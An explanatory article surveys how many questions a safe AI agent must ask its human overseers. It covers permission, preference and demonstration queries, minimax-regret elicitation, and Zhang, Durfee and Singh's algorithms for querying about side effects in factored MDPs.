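# How many questions a safe agent must ask its human overseers

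## What it means for an agent to ask first, and how its questions are counted

An AI agent that asks first consults a person whenever it does not know whether an action is acceptable, and does so before acting. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. People who give an agent a goal rarely list everything it must leave alone, and asking lets the agent fill in what they left out. But answering takes human attention, so an agent that asks about everything saves people no work, while one that asks too little may do damage. Researchers in planning, decision analysis and learning theory have tried to determine how many questions such an agent needs. A query is one question put to a human, the overseer is the human who answers, and query complexity is the number of queries needed to reach a stated goal, as a function of the size of the problem.

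### A robot, a switch and a carpet

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a household robot whose user tells it to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and leaves it dirty. A slower route goes through an open door, shifts one of two boxes in the way, and opens a second door to reach the switch. The slowest of the three goes around the boxes and disturbs only the second door. The robot doesn't know whether the user would mind any of this. The user might not, or might keep something fragile in one of the boxes and own a cat that slips out through open doors.

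The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (all the ways the robot and the building can be), a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each possible next state after taking action *a* in state *s*. It also has a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), a number that scores taking that action in that state. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the total reward the robot collects on average by following it. Ordinary planning is the search for the policy with the highest value. If every step has a small negative reward, a robot following that policy goes straight over the carpet.

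To specify what the robot may disturb, Zhang and colleagues split each state into features, such as the robot's location, whether a door is open, or whether the carpet is clean. Twenty features with two values each make more than a million states, but only twenty things to ask about. A feature is free if the robot may change it and locked if it may not. The robot starts out knowing that its own location and the switch are free, but not whether the carpet, the boxes or the doors are. To stay safe, it treats every feature of unknown status as locked until the overseer says otherwise.

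Many of the unknown features are irrelevant. An unknown feature is relevant if the best plan would change it under at least one possible set of permissions. The carpet is relevant because the robot would cross it if allowed. The second door and the two boxes are relevant because the robot would use them if the carpet were locked. A third box and a third door elsewhere in the building are irrelevant because the best plan would not touch them under any set of permissions.

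In this first version, the robot already has a safe way to the switch, perhaps a long one, and asks questions to find a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot starts with no route it knows to be safe. Every route to the switch changes something the robot doesn't know it may change, so it must ask until it either finds a safe plan or can show that none exists.

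### Permission, preference and demonstration

The robot's natural question is a request for permission, such as "Can I move box b1 away?" The answer settles the status of one feature but doesn't reveal how much the overseer cares about it. The robot also can't trade a restriction against efficiency, so it may not cross a locked carpet however much time that would save. To use the answer, the robot must already know how the building works and what the task is worth, so that permissions are the only information it lacks.

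An agent that asks preference questions treats a clean carpet as something the overseer might trade for other things. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from the difficulty people have putting exact numbers on what they want. Their agent knows how its actions change the world but knows only an upper and a lower limit for each reward. It asks bound queries of the form "Is *r*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *b*?", and a yes raises the lower limit while a no reduces the upper one. Regan and Boutilier point out that people can answer the same question by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, instead of judging a number. Their approach also extends to direct comparisons of two outcomes, two courses of events or two whole policies. Our robot might ask whether the overseer would rather have a dirty carpet or wait five minutes longer.

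When an agent requests a demonstration, it asks a simpler question, "What would you do here?" In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the overseer is a mentor who answers by showing the action they would take in the current state. The agent learns neither the reason for the action nor how good it was, and the mentor need not be an expert. The agent can start with much less information than Zhang and colleagues' robot has. It needs only a known class of policies that includes the mentor's and some way to judge how similar two states are, without a model of how its surroundings behave.

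The questions also differ in when the agent can ask them. The robot can settle permissions before it moves, and Regan and Boutilier let their agent ask about any state and any action, including ones it may never reach. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, a mentor answers only about the agent's current state. The agent therefore makes demonstration queries while it works, and their number depends on how long the work lasts.

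Questions and feedback can also be classified in other ways. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) sort a learning robot's questions into label, demonstration and feature queries. Some feature queries ask whether a feature is allowed to take a certain value, which is close to a request for permission. In a label query, the robot performs a motion and then asks whether it did so correctly. This works when the robot is practising scooping or pouring, but not when it might break a vase, because the answer comes after the action. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified human feedback along nine dimensions. Their classification includes corrections, free-form language and unintended signals such as facial expressions. Permissions, preferences and demonstrations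 cover a small part of that space, but an agent can ask for them before it acts, and each has a model precise enough to support a count of the questions.

### Ways of counting

A question about several features counts once per feature, because the user has to make a decision about each one. In slides on the switch problem, Zhang and colleagues have the robot ask "Is it okay if I move Box 1 or Box 2?", and the user replies that it may move the first but not the second. They call this a single query about two features, but the user has made two decisions. If bundled questions counted as one, a robot could ask about a hundred features in one sentence and still appear to ask little of its user. Equal counts need not mean equal effort, since a yes or no about a box is easier to give than a choice between two whole policies. People also make mistakes and get tired.

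A count of questions can describe the worst case or the average. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) defines both for any procedure that chooses each test, such as a question, based on earlier results. Such a procedure is a decision tree, with a question at each fork and a stopping point at the end of each branch. The worst-case count is the number of questions on the longest branch. The average count is the expected number of questions, given a probability for each possible set of answers.

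The robot without a known safe route shows how much these can differ. It needs permission either to dirty the carpet, or to open the second door and move one of two boxes. Suppose it asks about the carpet, then the door, then each box in turn, and stops as soon as it knows whether a safe route exists.

- If the carpet is free, it stops after one query.
- If the carpet and the door are both locked, it stops after two, knowing that no safe route exists.
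- If the carpet is locked and the door is free, it stops after three queries when the first box is free, and after four when it is not.

In the worst case, the agent asks four questions. If each feature is free with probability one half, independently of the others, the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 4 = 1.875. The average requires an estimate of those probabilities, but the worst case does not. Some counts combine the two approaches. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, average over chance events but assume the least favourable environment and mentor.

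The total number of questions an agent asks can rise while the rate at which it asks them falls. Let *T* be the horizon, the number of time steps for which the agent acts. If the agent asks √*T* questions, it asks 100 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. The total rises tenfold, while the rate drops from one question per hundred steps to one per thousand. Learning theorists call a quantity sublinear, or *o*(*T*), if its ratio to *T* goes to zero as *T* grows. Both papers by Plaut and co-workers treat an agent as becoming self-sufficient when its number of queries is *o*(*T*). The term fits because the agent needs help ever more rarely, but a mentor who stays on call may still face a total that grows without limit.

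The count also depends on whether the agent asks until it knows everything or only until it knows enough to act. The building has one carpet, three boxes and three doors, so a complete list of permissions takes seven queries. A robot that learns from its first query that the carpet is free can stop with six features still unknown.

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, make this distinction exact. They start with a set of hypotheses about the world and give each possible decision a region, which is the set of hypotheses under which it would succeed. Regions may overlap, since several decisions can succeed under the same hypothesis. Questioning ends when all the hypotheses that still fit the answers lie inside one region, even if many remain. For example, if someone would be happy with any horror film, the agent can choose one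 without asking for their favourite.

### Measures of complexity

The size of the problem has several measures too, and each kind of question tends to go with its own.

| Measure | What it captures | Usual kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | How many permissions could alter the agent's best plan | Permission |
| Reward parameters | How many separate numbers a full account of the overseer's wishes would contain | Preference |
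| VC dimension | How many states a class of policies can label with actions in every possible combination | Demonstration |
| Littlestone dimension | How many mistakes an opponent who picks states one at a time can force on the best learner | Demonstration |
| Dimension of the state space (*n*) | How many numbers it takes to describe a situation | Demonstration |
| Horizon (*T*) | How many steps the agent acts for, and so how many chances it has to meet something new | Demonstration |

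The number of reward parameters grows quickly. If each action in each state has its own reward, ten states and five actions require fifty parameters, although a reward built from a few features needs fewer.

VC dimension and Littlestone dimension both measure how rich a set of possible rules is, and so how hard the right one is to learn. In their standard form they apply to choices between two actions. Suppose the mentor lifts a box only if it weighs less than some limit, and the agent does not know the limit. For any single box, some limits would lead the mentor to lift it and others to refuse it. But no limit would lead the mentor to lift the heavier of two boxes and refuse the lighter, so the VC dimension of this class of rules is 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite if weights can take any value in a range. An opponent who chooses the boxes can always present one heavier than every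 box the mentor is known to lift and lighter than every box the mentor is known to refuse, then declare the agent's guess wrong. The class is therefore unlearnable when an opponent picks the boxes, despite its low VC dimension.

The dimension of the state space matters when an agent applies answers from one state to another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one state is almost as good in a similar state. The agent therefore needs an answered state near each new one. Along a line of length 1, ten evenly spaced points leave no gap wider than a tenth. A square needs a hundred points for the same spacing, and *n* dimensions need 10ⁿ. The dimension can be much larger than the number of relevant features, since a house may take hundreds of numbers to describe but contain only four things the robot would ever have reason to disturb.

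### Two senses of regret

Regret is how much worse an agent does than some comparison, and different fields choose different comparisons. In preference elicitation, the study of how to draw out what people want, the comparison is the best policy for the overseer's true wishes, whatever those turn out to be. Let *V*(*π*, *r*) be the value of policy *π* if the true reward function is *r*. Regan and Boutilier build the definition in stages:

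- The regret of *π* under *r* is the highest value any policy achieves under *r*, minus *V*(*π*, *r*).
- The maximum regret of *π* is its largest regret under any *r* that fits the overseer's answers so far.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any available policy can guarantee.

Say the robot can cross the carpet in two minutes or take a ten-minute detour. Each minute carries a penalty of 1, and dirtying the carpet carries a penalty somewhere between 0 and 20. Crossing has a maximum regret of 12, because its total penalty could be as high as 22 when the detour's is 10. The detour has a maximum regret of 8, which occurs if dirtying the carpet carries no penalty. The minimax regret is the smaller of the two, 8, so the robot takes the detour. If the overseer now says that the penalty for a dirty carpet is at least 10, the detour's maximum regret falls to zero. The detour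 is then provably the best plan, even though the robot still doesn't know the exact penalty. Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to permissions, but they compare questions instead of plans, measuring how much better the robot could have done by asking about a different set of features of the same size.

In online learning, an agent is judged on its performance while it learns, so its regret adds up step by step. Regret is usually measured against the best fixed policy in a given class, judged on the same sequence of states that the agent went through. An algorithm has "no regret" if its total regret over *T* steps is *o*(*T*), which means that the average per step goes to zero, although the total may be large.

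Plaut and colleagues (2025) instead compare the agent with its mentor, letting each run separately from the same starting state. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. A robot that matches a careless mentor has no regret by this measure, but may have a lot by Regan and Boutilier's. The separate runs matter most when a mistake is permanent. Suppose the robot falls down the stairs on its first step and breaks. Nothing it does afterwards makes a difference, so it does as well as any policy from then on if it is judged only on the states it actually went through. But its regret under Plaut and colleagues' definition grows with every step, because it is compared with a mentor who stayed on the landing and finished the job.

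## Choosing questions about preferences by minimax regret

An agent can use minimax regret to choose which questions to ask about the overseer's preferences and to judge when it knows enough to stop asking. In this section, regret means how far a plan falls short of the best plan, judged by the overseer's true preferences.

### From regret to a question

Let *R* be the set of reward functions that fit everything the overseer has said so far, and let *V*(*π*, *r*) again be the value of policy *π* under reward function *r*.

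- The pairwise regret of *π* against another policy *π′* is the most the overseer could lose by getting *π* instead of *π′*: PR(*π*, *π′*) = max over *r* in *R* of [*V*(*π′*, *r*) − *V*(*π*, *r*)].
- The maximum regret is then MR(*π*) = max over *π′* of PR(*π*, *π′*).
- The minimax regret is, as before, MMR(*R*) = min over *π* of MR(*π*).

The formulas describe a game in which the agent picks a policy, and then an opponent picks a reward function from *R* and a rival policy that beats the agent's by as much as possible. If the minimax regret is 3, the agent has a policy that no other policy can beat by more than 3, whichever reward function in *R* reflects what the overseer wants.

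Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion*, built a questioning procedure on this number, parts of which they had published in 2003 and 2005:

1. Compute the minimax regret and the plan that achieves it.
2. If that regret is acceptable, stop and use the plan.
3. Otherwise, ask a question.
4. Remove from *R* everything that conflicts with the answer, and return to step 1.

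Answers only ever remove possibilities, so the minimax regret can't rise along the way.

Suppose plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 3 + *x*, where *x* could be anything from 0 to 6. If the agent picks A, the worst case is *x* = 6, when B would have been worth 9 and the overseer loses 4. If it picks B, the worst case is *x* = 0, and the overseer loses 2. The minimax regret is therefore 2, and B is the better choice for now. If a possible loss of 2 is too much, the agent can ask, "Is *x* at least 2?" The answer shows whether B is worth at least 5, so the agent knows which plan is best and the regret falls to zero after one question. Finding *x* to within 0.1 would take about six yes/no questions, because halving an interval of length 6 six times leaves a width of 0.094.

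Most earlier work on planning in incompletely specified MDPs used a different rule, maximin, which picks the plan with the highest worst-case value. In the example, maximin picks A because it guarantees 5 and B guarantees only 3, despite a possible loss of 4. Maximin also gives the agent little reason to ask anything. If the overseer answers that *x* is below 2, the guaranteed value is still 5. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that when any blend of two available options is also available, no set of questions fixed in advance can improve the guaranteed value in the worst case. Their proof doesn't apply to regret, which in the example falls from 2 to 0 on either answer.

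### Two ways to pick a bound query

Boutilier and colleagues, like Regan and Boutilier, tested their method with bound queries, which are yes/no questions about one number. In the gamble form, the agent might ask people whether they would rather have a particular rental car, or a 70% chance of the best car and a 30% chance of the worst. If they answer "I don't know", the agent can record that the two options are close in value. The agent only asks about values between the number's current limits, so no answer can contradict an earlier one, though an answer can still be wrong.

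The simplest strategy is "halve largest gap", in which the agent finds the parameter with the widest gap between its upper and lower limits and asks about the midpoint. Boutilier and colleagues proved a limit on how many questions this takes. They treat a person's utility function as a sum of parts, add up the widest gap in each part, and call the total *m*. The minimax regret can't exceed *m*, since no option's value is uncertain by more than that. If there are *n* parameters, every *n* questions cut *m* at least in half, so the minimax regret is at most *ε* after *n* log₂(*m*/*ε*) questions. With 160 parameters, getting from *m* to a hundredth of *m* takes a little over a thousand questions. No strategy can avoid needing a number of questions that grows in proportion to *n* when each attribute contributes separately to the total utility, all the gaps are equal, and every combination of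 attributes is available.

"Current solution" is a heuristic with no comparable guarantee. The agent asks about the parameter with the widest gap among those that affect its own minimax-regret plan or the opponent's best reply. For MDPs, Regan and Boutilier multiply each gap by how often the plan is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less, so a wide gap about a room that neither plan enters gets zero weight. Some answers may leave the regret unchanged.

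Both strategies ask at the midpoint, which isn't always the best place. In the example, they would ask whether *x* is at least 3, although 2 would be a better threshold. If *x* is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, each midpoint question has an even chance of settling the matter, so the agent needs two questions on average. If *x* is exactly 2, the agent never finishes, because the midpoints approach 2 without reaching it. Tolerating a small regret removes this problem, which is one reason to stop once regret is acceptable instead of requiring it to be zero.

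### How many questions the experiments took

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and five actions, and on a computing problem in which an agent shares three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. Boutilier and colleagues studied choices that have no time dimension and in which some combinations of attributes are impossible. One of their problems had almost 48 million possible houses to choose from, and another had 62 billion possible rental cars. In all four cases, simulated people answered every question correctly. The table gives average results for the current-solution strategy.

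| Problem | Parameters | Minimax regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs (Regan and Boutilier) | 50 | Falls to zero | Fewer than 100 |
| Sharing computing resources (Regan and Boutilier) | 900 | Falls almost to zero | About 200 |
| Choosing a house (Boutilier and colleagues) | 160 | Falls from 40% of the best value to under 5% | About 120 |
| Choosing a rental car (Boutilier and colleagues) | 150 or 435 | Falls from 18% of the best value to under 2% | 80 |

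Regret on the car problem fell almost to zero within 160 questions. Boutilier and co-workers give the problem's model 435 parameters in one passage and 150 in another, so this could be about one question per parameter or closer to one for every three parameters.

The agent needed up to two questions per parameter on the random MDPs and less than a quarter of one on the server problem. The larger problem needed fewer questions per parameter because it had more structure, and most of its rewards did not affect which plan was best. The agent asked about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. On the random MDPs, it asked nothing about most pairs and as many as eight questions about a few. When it finished, the combined width of all the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value. Halve largest gap reduced it to 15.6%, yet its regret fell more slowly. It learned far more about the simulated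 person's preferences, but much of that information did not help it choose a plan.

Halve largest gap did much worse than current solution on the cars too, because it ignores which cars exist and so asked about combinations that no agency could supply, such as luxury sedans with four-cylinder engines. On the houses it did reasonably well, though still worse than current solution. The formula for halve largest gap allows at least 480 questions for the improvement that current solution achieved on the houses in about 120. On small problems, Boutilier and colleagues also tried a strategy that needs much more computation because it works out the effect of every possible question before choosing one, and current solution reduced regret almost as quickly.

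Regan and Boutilier compared minimax regret with maximin, using the same two ways of choosing questions for each. Minimax regret led to much better policies, as measured by the simulated person's true rewards. After the first few questions, its policies also had a higher guaranteed value, even though that is what maximin maximizes. Maximin did worse because of the questions it asked. On the server problem, maximin with the current-solution strategy spread its questions over 68% of the state-action pairs, so it narrowed the possible rewards for the important pairs less.

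### Is the worst case worth guarding against?

Worst-case regret can be far higher than the regret a person would actually suffer. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* (Hines, 2011) simulated 500 people, each choosing among ten risky decisions. Before any questions, the average minimax regret was 0.451, but the decisions chosen by minimizing worst-case regret had an average true regret of only 0.052. Assuming that everyone prefers more to less cut these figures to 0.123 and 0.008, though the ratio between them grew. An agent that waits for the minimax regret to fall may therefore keep asking questions long after it has found a good plan. On Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs, the agent had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but needed more questions to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

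The agent can't assume that the true regret is a tenth of the worst case, because Hines also proved that, whatever the answers so far, some possible person's true regret equals the worst case. His alternative is "probabilistic regret", a limit that holds with a stated probability, such as 95%, and can be estimated from the answers of earlier people. This requires evidence about how preferences vary, and it gives up the guarantee. Boutilier and colleagues mention that clients using preference elicitation for procurement objected to assurances that were only probable, because they wanted a firm limit on how much money they might be forgoing. When an agent asks questions to avoid doing harm, the case for asking enough to guarantee the limit is at least as strong.

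Decision theorists have also long criticized minimax regret because adding an option that the agent won't choose can change what it does choose. Add to the earlier example a plan C, worth 8 − *x*. C has a maximum regret of 7, so the agent rejects it. But if *x* is 0, C is worth 8 and B only 3, which raises B's maximum regret from 2 to 5. A's stays at 4, so the agent switches from B to A. The recommendation, and the questions that follow from it, can therefore depend on which plans the designer thought to include. Boutilier and colleagues accept this criticism of minimax regret as a general theory of choice, but they use the rule only to limit the damage from a system's ignorance of what its user wants. If the questions continue until the maximum regret is zero, the problem disappears, because the chosen plan is then the best one for every preference still possible.

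The more practical objection is computing time. To find the maximum regret of a policy exactly, Regan and Boutilier had to solve an optimization problem with a yes/no variable for every state-action pair, which was feasible only for small MDPs. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The person has to wait while the next question is computed, and on the car problem, current solution took 83 seconds per question on the computers of the time.

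Boutilier and colleagues found that the questions were virtually as good when they cut off the computation after five seconds. They also tried a strategy that chooses questions without calculating minimax regret. It asks about the widest gap in either the option with the highest possible value or the option with the highest guaranteed value. This took a tenth of a second per question and did about as well on houses. Regan and Boutilier let the yes/no variables take fractional values, which brought each calculation on the server problem to under three seconds and kept the average error in minimax regret well under 10%. Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, looked for a faster way to list the policies that could be optimal under some reward function. Even so, *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025)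 replaces regret with a statistical model of the person's choices, because regret is too slow for real-time use and because inconsistent answers can rule out every possible preference.

### Asking people to compare whole options

In a comparison query, a person chooses which of two complete options they prefer. If their preferences are a weighted sum of attributes, such as time taken and mess made, each answer rules out every set of weights that would have produced the opposite choice. Geometrically, each answer cuts the space of possible weights with a flat plane and discards one side. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes the main difficulty as finding pairs of options that shrink this space efficiently. Under the current-solution strategy, the pair is the agent's minimax-regret plan and the opponent's reply. If the person prefers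 the agent's plan, the pairwise regret between the two options drops to zero.

Vayanos and colleagues choose each pair for its effect on the final recommendation, not for how much of the space it removes. In tests on random data with 50 simulated people, their method's worst-case regret averaged 0.38 on a normalized scale, against 0.77 for random questions and 0.58 for the best competing method. Two methods that try to shrink the space as fast as possible had regrets of 0.82 and 0.83, slightly worse than asking at random. As with halve largest gap, trying to learn as much as possible about a person was a poor way to reach a decision.

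They then applied the method to housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, using records of 22,165 people from 16 local systems to construct 25 possible allocation rules. Each rule had 17 attributes that measured its effectiveness, its fairness and how easy it was to understand. Seven questions were always enough to find the best rule when the simulated answers were consistent, and led to a rule ranked sixth or better when the answers were somewhat inconsistent. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm* (2023) applied the same procedure outside simulation to the question of which COVID-19 patients should have priority.

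Needing only seven questions for 17 attributes depends on having a short, fixed list of options. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the weights themselves. They asked people to compare possible results of a heart-transplant system on six objectives, including years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Those who gave up did so after about eight. The weights then predicted 76% of each person's answers to ten further questions. In simulations, the new method needed fewer questions than a version of minimax regret adapted to the same goal, but the two aren't directly comparable because minimax regret is designed to stop long before the weights are known.

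The weights are worth learning because they remain useful when the available options change, for example when medical practice or the supply of organs changes. Questions chosen to settle one decision may not help with the next. An agent that knows only that *x* is at least 2 can choose between A and B, but if someone adds a plan worth 8, it has to ask again. Minimax regret therefore saves the most questions when an agent faces one large decision, and fewer when it faces many different ones.

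How quickly the number of questions grows with the number of objectives, *d*, depends heavily on what the agent can assume about the form of the preferences. Zilberstein and colleagues show that learning the *d* objectives' weights to within *ε* takes at least on the order of *d* log(1/*ε*) comparisons, however the agent chooses them. That is manageable for six objectives and probably for sixty. If the agent can assume only that more of each objective is never worse, finding the outcome that best satisfies two such people can require a number of yes/no answers that grows exponentially with *d*. Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of questions. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) assumes that a person cares about only a few of many attributes, and reports low regret with substantially less questioning on both synthetic and real data.

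## Asking which side effects are allowed

An agent can settle a permission with one yes-or-no question, while learning a preference can take many rounds because each answer only narrows a range. So an agent that asks only for permissions never needs more queries than there are features of unknown status, and often needs far fewer. In a 2018 paper, Zhang and colleagues work out which permissions could matter to a robot that already has a safe plan, and which of them it should ask for if the overseer will consider only a few. Their 2020 paper deals with a robot that has no safe plan yet.

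### Planning with unknown features locked

Zhang and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints, to find the best plan that treats every unknown feature as locked. The program chooses values for *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. It maximizes the total of *x*(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*), with *x* fixed at zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The resulting plan has no chance of changing such a feature, even temporarily.

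This restriction applies to the plan that the robot carries out, so the robot's safety doesn't depend on how well it chooses its questions. If it asks poor questions, it may end up with a slow plan or no plan, but it will never cross a carpet without permission. Designers can therefore use fast approximations to choose questions without making the robot less safe.

### Finding the relevant features

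To see which features are relevant, the robot works out what it would do under different sets of permissions. A dominating policy is a plan that would be best under at least one division of the unknown features into free and locked. A feature is relevant if some dominating policy changes it. The building with the switch has seven unknown features, so there are 2⁷ = 128 divisions. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, DomPolicies, avoids planning for most of them. It starts with nothing locked, then locks only features that some best plan has already changed.

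1. With nothing locked, the best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, the best plan moves the first box and opens the second door, so both of these are relevant.
3. With the carpet and the first box locked, the best plan moves the second box and opens the second door. The second box is relevant too.
4. With the carpet and the second door locked, no plan that changes an unknown feature is worth following.
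5. With the carpet and both boxes locked, the best plan goes around the boxes and opens the second door, which adds nothing new.

The four relevant features have 16 subsets, and the algorithm has planned for five of them. It can skip the other 11 because the best plan with some features locked is still the best with more features locked, as long as it doesn't change any of them. Crossing the carpet remains best for the seven other subsets that leave the carpet free. The plan from step 2 doesn't touch the second box, so it also covers the subset containing the carpet and the second box. Step 4 covers the three larger subsets that contain both the carpet and the second door.

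DomPolicies finds every dominating policy. Each dominating policy is the best one when some set *L* of features is locked. The algorithm has already found the best policy with only those features in *L* locked, if any, that it identified as relevant. That policy changes none of the other features in *L*, because otherwise the algorithm would have listed them as relevant. So it is also the best policy with all of *L* locked.

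The rule saves more planning in some layouts than in others. If the best route crosses one carpet, the next best crosses a different one, and so on through *n* carpets, the algorithm plans only *n* + 1 times. In a three-carpet layout that Zhang and colleagues describe, it plans for half of the subsets. In the worst case, it plans for all 2ʳ subsets of the *r* relevant features.

### Choosing a few permissions to ask for at once

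Suppose the overseer will accept one interruption and consider at most *k* features, each of which counts as one query. The robot already has a safe plan and looks for the bundle of *k* features that will improve it most. Let *u*(*q*, *C*) be the value of the best plan the robot can follow after asking about bundle *q*, if *C* is the set of features the overseer would allow it to change. The robot can use only permissions it asked for, so a feature in *C* but not in *q* doesn't help. It chooses by the same minimax-regret method as for preferences, with bundles of size *k* in place of plans. The pairwise regret of *q* against another bundle *q′* is the maximum over *C* of [*u*(*q′*, *C*) − *u*(*q*, *C*)], and the robot asks about the bundle whose maximum regret is smallest.

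The slides by Zhang and colleagues include an example with three carpets in which the robot can ask about two (*k* = 2). On the first stretch, the robot can cross carpet 1 at no cost, cross carpet 3 at a cost of 10, or avoid both at a cost of 20. On the second stretch, it can cross carpet 2 at no cost or go around it at a cost of 1. The best plan crosses carpets 1 and 2, so a greedy method asks about those two. But if the overseer refuses carpet 1 and would have allowed carpet 3, the first stretch costs 20 instead of 10, so the maximum regret is 10. It is better to ask about carpet 1 and its fallback, carpet 3, even though carpet 2 is on the best route. The worst that can happen then is that the robot goes around carpet 2 when it could have crossed it, for a maximum regret of 1.

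Comparing every bundle takes a long time, since ten relevant features have 210 subsets of size four. The comparison is simpler because the imaginary opponent only has to choose among dominating policies that change at most *k* unknown features. Zhang and colleagues also prove two theorems that let the robot skip most bundles.

The first determines when the robot has looked at enough features. The robot starts with any bundle, finds the plan an opponent would choose to make that bundle look worst, and adds the features that plan changes to a working set. It then does the same for other bundles drawn from the working set. Once no opponent's plan changes an unknown feature outside the set, the best bundle within it is the best overall. In the layout where each of *n* routes crosses one carpet and the routes are ranked from best to worst, if the robot considers asking about carpets 1 and 2, the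 opponent's plan crosses carpet 3. For every other pair drawn from these three carpets, the opponent's plan crosses carpet 1 or 2. The robot can ignore the rest, so with ten carpets it considers three pairs instead of 45. Other layouts allow no such saving, and the robot has to evaluate every pair.

The second theorem lets the robot discard a bundle without evaluating it. The opponent's strongest plan against bundle A changes certain features. If bundle B covers none of them except ones that A also covers, B leaves the robot no better off against that plan than A does. B's maximum regret is then at least as high as A's, so the robot can discard B.

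### When careful selection pays

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot travelled from the bottom-left corner to a switch at the top right, moving up, right or diagonally. Entering a carpeted square carried no penalty and entering any other square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot usually preferred the carpets. The left column and the top row never had carpets, so a safe route always existed. They scored each bundle from 0, if it achieved the smallest maximum regret possible for any bundle, to 1, if its answers gave the robot no useful information.

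The careful method always scored 0. The main alternative was a greedy heuristic called Chain of Adversaries, which repeatedly finds the plan the robot would most regret not being able to follow and adds that plan's features to the bundle. It did nearly as well for small *k* but fell behind as *k* grew. When *k* was close to the number of unknown features, all the methods found good bundles because they had to leave out few features. Even random choice could do well when the number of relevant features was only slightly above *k*. Zhang and colleagues report the largest gap with four questions and ten relevant features. In a shorter version of the work, *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) write that the benefit of the careful method grows with the opportunities to be selective, although the greedy heuristic takes less computing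 time.

Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret for an overseer who allows each feature with some probability *p*. When *p* was very low, the choice of questions hardly mattered because the answer was nearly always no. When *p* was close to 1, the greedy heuristic did about as well as careful selection, since its optimistic assumption about the best route was usually correct. Careful selection did better at values of *p* between these extremes.

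They then let the overseer allow the robot to open a door on condition that it closed the door again. The greedy heuristic used both its questions on the same door, asking whether it was locked and whether it had to be closed afterwards. The careful method asked about the door and the carpet. Closing a door takes one extra step, so knowing whether it may stay open is worth less than knowing whether the carpet is free.

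These tests fix the number of questions and measure the quality of the resulting plan, so they provide little evidence of how many questions the robot would need to reach a given quality.

### When the robot knows no safe plan

In the 2020 version of the problem, the robot has three routes. It can cross the carpet, or it can go through the second door after moving either the first box or the second. Zhang and colleagues require the robot to reach the switch, because otherwise it could satisfy every safety constraint by standing still. The robot asks about one feature at a time and knows the probability that the overseer will allow each one. It stops when it has permission for everything on some route, or when the overseer has refused something on every route. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average.

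Both stopping conditions are set-cover problems, in which the task is to pick as few items as possible so that every set in a given list contains at least one picked item.

- To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot needs refusals that hit every route. Its list is {carpet}, {box 1, door 2} and {box 2, door 2}. Refusals for the carpet and the door are enough.
- To prove that a safe plan exists, the robot needs permissions that hit every blocking set. A blocking set is a smallest possible group of features that would close every route if the overseer refused them all. Here the blocking sets are {carpet, door 2} and {carpet, box 1, box 2}. Permission for the carpet hits both, and so does permission for the door and one box.

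Zhang and colleagues took the idea of a blocking set from linear programming, where an "irreducible infeasible set" is a group of constraints that can't all be met, but could be if any one of them were dropped. Their formula for computing blocking sets is narrower than their definition, because it requires a blocking set to share exactly one feature with each route. The formula works for the switch problem, but it fails if three routes need features 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3. Any two of these features form a blocking set, but one route needs both, so the formula yields no blocking sets. A robot should therefore use the definition.

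In ordinary set cover, any item you pick counts towards the cover. Here, the robot picks a feature to ask about, but the overseer's answer determines which of the two lists it counts towards.

### Which feature to ask about next

Finding the best order of questions means considering every state of knowledge the robot could reach. Each relevant feature can be free, locked or still unknown, so *r* features give 3ʳ states, or nearly 4.8 million for 14 features. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose one question at a time. They justify this with adaptive submodularity, a property Golovin and Krause introduced. A problem has this property if the expected gain from a question never rises as other answers come in. Here, the expected gain towards finding a safe plan is the chance of a yes multiplied by the number of blocking sets that contain the feature and have no permitted feature yet. More answers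 never increase that number. The same argument applies to refusals and routes.

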